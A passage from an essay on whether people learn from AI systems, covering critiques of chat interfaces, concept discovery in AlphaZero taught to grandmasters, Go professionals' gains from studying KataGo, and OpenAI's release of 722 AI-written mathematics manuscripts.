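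### Chat as the main interface

Since 2022 most people have used generative models through chat, where they type a request and read the answer, with no special operations to internalise. *Why Chatbots Are Not the Future*, a designer's essay from 2023, objects that an empty text box doesn't show what the system can do, and that people who delegate most of a task but must still make decisions end up feeling like machine operators. It calls for tools that let writers "sculpt prose like clay" by moving through latent space, which is almost exactly what Carter and Nielsen had proposed.

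Other critics want more ordinary interfaces. Jakob Nielsen, in *The Articulation Barrier*, warned that prompts require users to write articulate prose, which is hard for half the population even in rich countries. *Chat is the least interesting interface to LLMs* (2026) argues that people tend to prefer buttons, sliders and date pickers to writing long passages. These are good reasons to add controls, but Carter and Michael Nielsen considered familiar controls too conventional to change anyone's thinking.

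*The case against conversational interfaces* (2025) points out that enthusiasts had already announced the age of conversation with Siri and smart speakers, but people kept using computers as before. That pattern may have ended, since Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues report in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) that the AI industry has rapidly converged on chatbots. They argue that this choice of interface is not neutral and that chatbots often serve people badly in complex or high-stakes situations.

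Chat also has defenders. According to Metacast's summary of a 2025 interview, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, discussed how well chat had lasted despite predictions that it would become obsolete. *Chat is Going to Eat the World* argues that chat suits people because they often start with only a vague idea of what they want. Menus and filters require them to know already, while a conversation lets them work it out and change their minds. The font tool has the same weakness as menus and filters, because a designer has to know which quality to collect examples of.

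Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT at OpenAI, took a middle position. According to *Nick Turley on ChatGPT*, he thought natural language was right but turn-based chat was not the final form. He compared ChatGPT to MS-DOS, the text-only system that came before Windows, and thought AI should be able to produce its own interfaces. That would make it much easier to try out new operations, though someone would still have to judge which were worth learning.

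Unlike the font tool, a chatbot can also state a principle in words. A beginner can ask why the space inside a bold "A" stays open and get an explanation, so a chatbot could in principle pass Victor's test. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, Sarkar (2025) wants AI to develop in roughly this direction, beyond the role of an assistant.

People may not use chat this way. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Nielsen in 2026, said that AI let him move through some subjects faster, but he was not sure he was learning better. He could always ask the chatbot another question, which made it easy to avoid the hardest thinking. Nielsen agreed that such conversations can replace work a person should be doing, and thought they were seductive because they are also somewhat useful.

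## What people have learned from the inside of models

Researchers can check whether people learn from an AI system more easily in board games than in conversation. They can compare a player's unaided moves from before and after studying with a program. Chess and Go programs are also much stronger than any person, so they may well contain knowledge that people lack.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched inside AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by playing against itself, for ideas that people did not have, and taught them to grandmasters. This is the closest anyone has come to testing microscope AI, and with it Carter and Nielsen's hope that a trained model could give people new concepts to think with.

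In the earlier paper *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) looked for familiar ideas and found that they could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts that humans did not already have. Their example of what they were looking for was move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a very strong move that surprised both Lee and the commentators.

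### Finding a plan in the activations

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search program. The network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. The search program uses these outputs to explore sequences of moves and choose the next move. Schut and colleagues needed both parts because they were looking for plans, which unfold over several moves.

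For each starting position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and a line that it rejected, and recorded the network's activations after every move. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in these activations, as boldness does in the font tool. They then looked for a vector v that gives the preferred line a higher score at every step:

```
minimise     |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + ...
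such that    v·z⁺(t) ≥ v·z⁻(t)   after every move t
```

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in the rejected one. Keeping the sum of the absolute values small makes most entries of v zero, so that the concept contains nothing irrelevant. A vector of nothing but zeros would also meet the condition as written, so suppose the preferred line has to score at least 1 point higher:

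| | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| After move 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| After move 2 | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

The vector (1, 0) gives scores of 2 against 1 and then 3 against 1, which is enough. The vector (1, −1) works too, but its absolute values add up to 2 instead of 1, so the program picks (1, 0).

The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that are good because they avoid something, such as losing a piece. They ignored pairs of lines that scored about equally in the search. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, which left fewer vectors that fit and made it less likely that one vector mixed several concepts.

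To make an attribute vector, a designer has to choose examples of a known quality. This method instead uses the search to sort the examples, so it can find a concept that nobody was looking for, but nobody knows what the resulting vector means.

### Keeping what is new and teachable

Many of these vectors represented familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To improve their chances of finding new ideas, Schut and colleagues had started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates two such strong versions must have come late in training.

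They then tested whether a weaker program could learn each concept. They collected other positions, which they called prototypes, that satisfied the same inequalities. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on less than a fifth of the best moves. It trained on some of the prototypes and was tested on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that student learned significantly less. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

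The last filter measured novelty by comparing how well a concept vector could be rebuilt from the main directions in grandmasters' games and from those in AlphaZero's games. Suppose the concept is (3, 4), the main direction in human games is (1, 0), and the main direction in AlphaZero's games is (0.6, 0.8). The closest vector along the human direction is (3, 0), which leaves a squared error of 16. AlphaZero's direction multiplied by 5 gives the concept exactly, so the novelty score is the difference between the two errors, 16. The real calculation used many directions at once, and the researchers kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave a smaller error for every number of directions they used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

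There was some room for such concepts, but not much. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 independent directions and those from human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The novelty score also depends on what grandmasters have played, so an idea they already know could score as novel if it seldom comes up in games.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions. In the first phase, each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated or explained the concepts in words.

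In one puzzle, a grandmaster chose the natural move, moving a bishop to e3. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to g5, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The pawn move weakens the defence of Black's king, so White can give up the queen, worth 9 points in the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth 6 together, and still have the better position. Without that pawn move, the sacrifice would lose the game.

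All four players solved a larger share of the puzzles after the lesson:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Across the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept is treated as a separate observation, the reported counts imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant, but by a smaller margin.

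Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept and list several things besides learning that could have affected it. The split between first and last puzzles was random, so with 12 puzzles a player could well get an easier set the second time. The lesson may also have taught the players more generally that the answer in this test is usually a strange quiet move. The researchers thought this less likely with such experienced players, who look for unobvious moves anyway. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, so the scores measure agreement with the program.

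A comparison group of grandmasters would have helped with most of this. The researchers used a student network trained on random positions as a comparison for the networks, but they describe no similar comparison for the people. If four other grandmasters had studied AlphaZero's moves in a random collection of difficult positions and improved just as much, the concept vectors would have added nothing.

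The grandmasters saw only positions and moves from AlphaZero, which anyone can get by running the program. Its activations determined which positions went together in a lesson. That grouping is the only part of the lesson that came from the program's internals, and nobody has yet tested whether it helped the grandmasters.

### Words for unfamiliar concepts

The players also had no name for what they had learned. Schut and colleagues described the concept behind the bishop puzzle as tactics that use the opponent's weaknesses for long-term and defensive ends, often by improving the placement of White's pieces, but warned that this description might not capture it. They also drew a graph of the concept's links to known concepts, which connected it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The graph shows roughly where the concept lies among familiar ones but does not define it.

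They suspected that language was part of the trouble, because any description has to use words for ideas people already have. A new concept might need a new word. Been Kim, one of the team, pursued this idea with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in a 2025 proposal to coin new words for machine concepts.

A new word for a model's concept is useful only if people apply it to the same things the concept covers. Researchers could check this in chess, where a concept vector gives every line of play a score. They could show a player unfamiliar lines, ask which ones fit the new word, and compare the answers with the scores. A player who passed this test would have learned the concept in a stricter sense than one who found AlphaZero's move, because players can often choose the same move for different reasons.

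In 2025, Kim and others made a second proposal, agentic interpretability, in which the model teaches its user. The grandmasters, by contrast, had a fixed amount of time and could not ask questions. Schut and colleagues suggested letting players try their own move against AlphaZero and see how it replies. The grandmaster who put the bishop on e3 straight away could then have discovered why the queen sacrifice fails without the extra pawn move, instead of inferring it from the winning line.

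Relying on such a teacher to explain itself raises the same problem as relying on one model to understand another. A language model's account of its own reasoning is harder to verify than a chess program's moves, which a strong player can check.

### What Go players learned from moves alone

Since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, professional Go players have studied with programs such as KataGo, which is freely available and stronger than any person. They learn from these programs' moves and estimates of who is winning, without looking at the activations.

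Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking the first 60 moves of each game. They used KataGo to choose its own best move in every position and to estimate the chance of winning after each of the two moves:

```
quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move
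                 − win rate after the player's move)
```

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the quality of the player's move is 97. By this measure, the quality of professional play rose little for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The researchers also found the first move in each game that made the sequence of moves unlike any earlier game in the collection. These novel moves began to come earlier, and they got better. Taking ordinary moves before the strong programs as zero, the estimates are:

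| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves, those that departed from known lines of play, used to be about 0.6 points worse on average than other moves, and afterwards they were about 0.1 points worse. They had improved by nearly twice as much as the other moves. Shin and colleagues left open whether the novelty caused any of the overall improvement.

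The researchers checked in several ways whether players had simply memorised the program's moves. About 60% of the moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game, which makes the best moves practically impossible to memorise. So did moves played immediately after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations. The trend in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 computer-generated moves to the collection, treated as if they predated 2016, so that moves copied from a program would be less likely to count as novel.

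This is good evidence that players were not copying whole sequences. It is weaker evidence that they were not copying local patterns, since a player could memorise how to handle one corner and use it in a game that is new as a whole. The play was also evaluated with KataGo, and players train with programs of that kind, so some of the rise may reflect a shared style.

Timing alone does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, but military service in South Korea provided a comparison. Nearly all men there serve for 18 to 24 months, and some professional Go players were in the army when the programs came out. *Computers and chess masters*, a review, reports that players without access to the programs did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Soldiers probably also had less time for Go, which could explain part of the difference.

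The review also summarises *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making*, in which Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023) examined 749,190 moves. Move quality rose by over half a percentage point within a year of a free program's release in early 2017, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. The gains were largest early in the game, when uncertainty is highest, and younger players improved more than older ones.

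### Harder positions, and more mistakes in them

A different measure gives an earlier starting date. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) studied how entangled the fights on the board are. They treated groups of stones and contested areas as points in a network. To find the links, they repeatedly put a stone on a random empty spot and used KataGo to see which groups and areas changed their likely owner together. Their measure of tension is the network's largest eigenvalue. If two groups are linked with strength 0.5 and nothing else is, the tension is 0.5. Three separate pairs like that still give 0.5, but three groups all linked to one another at that strength give 1, because a move that affects one affects both others.

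Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady from 1980 to 2007 and rose after 2008, well before AlphaGo. It peaked between 2016 and 2019, then settled at a higher level than before. Cerioli and colleagues note that the early rise coincided with the first Go programs to use a new kind of search, though these programs were much weaker than professionals. The timing alone doesn't establish that the programs caused the rise, and something else may have begun to change the game then.

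More tension does not necessarily mean better play, since random moves produce the most tension for most of a game and beginners produce more than masters. But the professionals' tension, like the engines', came from coordination across the whole board rather than from close fighting. The professionals' error rate in balanced positions still rose through the late middlegame, while a mixed group of engines seemed to keep theirs low. So people seem to have learned to enter more complicated positions faster than they have learned to manage them.

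### Skill, understanding and variety

Tournament players cannot use a program during a game, so the improvement in their moves is a skill they have kept, whereas someone who uses a calculator may not get better at arithmetic without it. This only partly answers Victor's question of whether a tool leaves people understanding more, because players can improve without understanding why their moves are better.

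Even top Go players do not understand all of the AI programs' moves, according to an article by Michelle Kim for MIT Technology Review, which towforce (2026) quoted on a chess forum. One said the program seemed to be thinking in a higher dimension. Lee Sedol, who had learned Go as an art, said that "if you copy your moves from an answer key, that's no longer art". According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now train every day by replicating the programs' moves rather than developing their own style. The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches the program's choice more than 37% of the time.

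Openings may also have become more alike. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) analysed the first eight moves of nearly 70,000 professional games and found that players changed their opening patterns significantly after 2017. As the study's title indicates, knowledge advanced while diversity fell. Diversity can fall even if novel moves come earlier, as Shin and colleagues found they do. Suppose 100 players used to choose among ten openings, but 90 of them now play the same first eight moves and then each plays a different new move. Those 90 games all become novel at move 9, even though the openings are less diverse than before.

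Carter and Nielsen had worried about this kind of sameness in fonts and drawings. In Go, it accompanied better play, so a player who wants to win has little reason to resist it. A type designer might resist it, because there is no agreed way to score a typeface.

The Go evidence is far stronger than the chess evidence because it covers thousands of players over decades, while the chess evidence covers four people and about a hundred puzzle attempts. It also shows that experts can learn a good deal from a superhuman program without anyone examining its internals. Go players had good conditions for learning this way, since a game gives quick and clear feedback and they could give the program any position and see its move.

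### Seven hundred mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians received machine results under much less helpful conditions on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, from theoretical computer science, and of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis.

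Readers could see very little of how the model reached its results. OpenAI released shortened summaries of its reasoning for only 10 of the 372 groups and did not publish the prompts. Nobody outside the company can run the model, so a mathematician puzzled by a step cannot ask it for another example or try a variation, the way a Go player can with KataGo.

Unlike a chess move, a proof contains its own justification, and a patient reader may need nothing else to confirm it. But the manuscripts are not always readable. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior colleague of the writer who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. It was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately. If many of the other papers are as hard to read, the release created a lot of research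 debt in a day.

The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. It revised another 14 to fix proofs, statements, assumptions and citations. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI told the website Retraction Watch that it had released about half of the results without full verification. The independent panel of mathematicians that the company had consulted about the release did not endorse the findings.

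About 42% of the main results also have proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A successful check in Lean would rule out a mistake like the sign error. It cannot show whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians meant, whether the result is new or whether it matters, and it does not make the argument easier to follow.

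Mathematicians quoted in the press worried about errors, and also about whether others could build on these proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that work on a hard problem often produces techniques and connections that are worth more than the answer. OpenAI has promised workshops on the results and clearer explanations in future releases. Their success could be tested as in the grandmasters' third phase, by asking mathematicians who have studied one of the proofs to use its method on a problem that the model has not solved for them.
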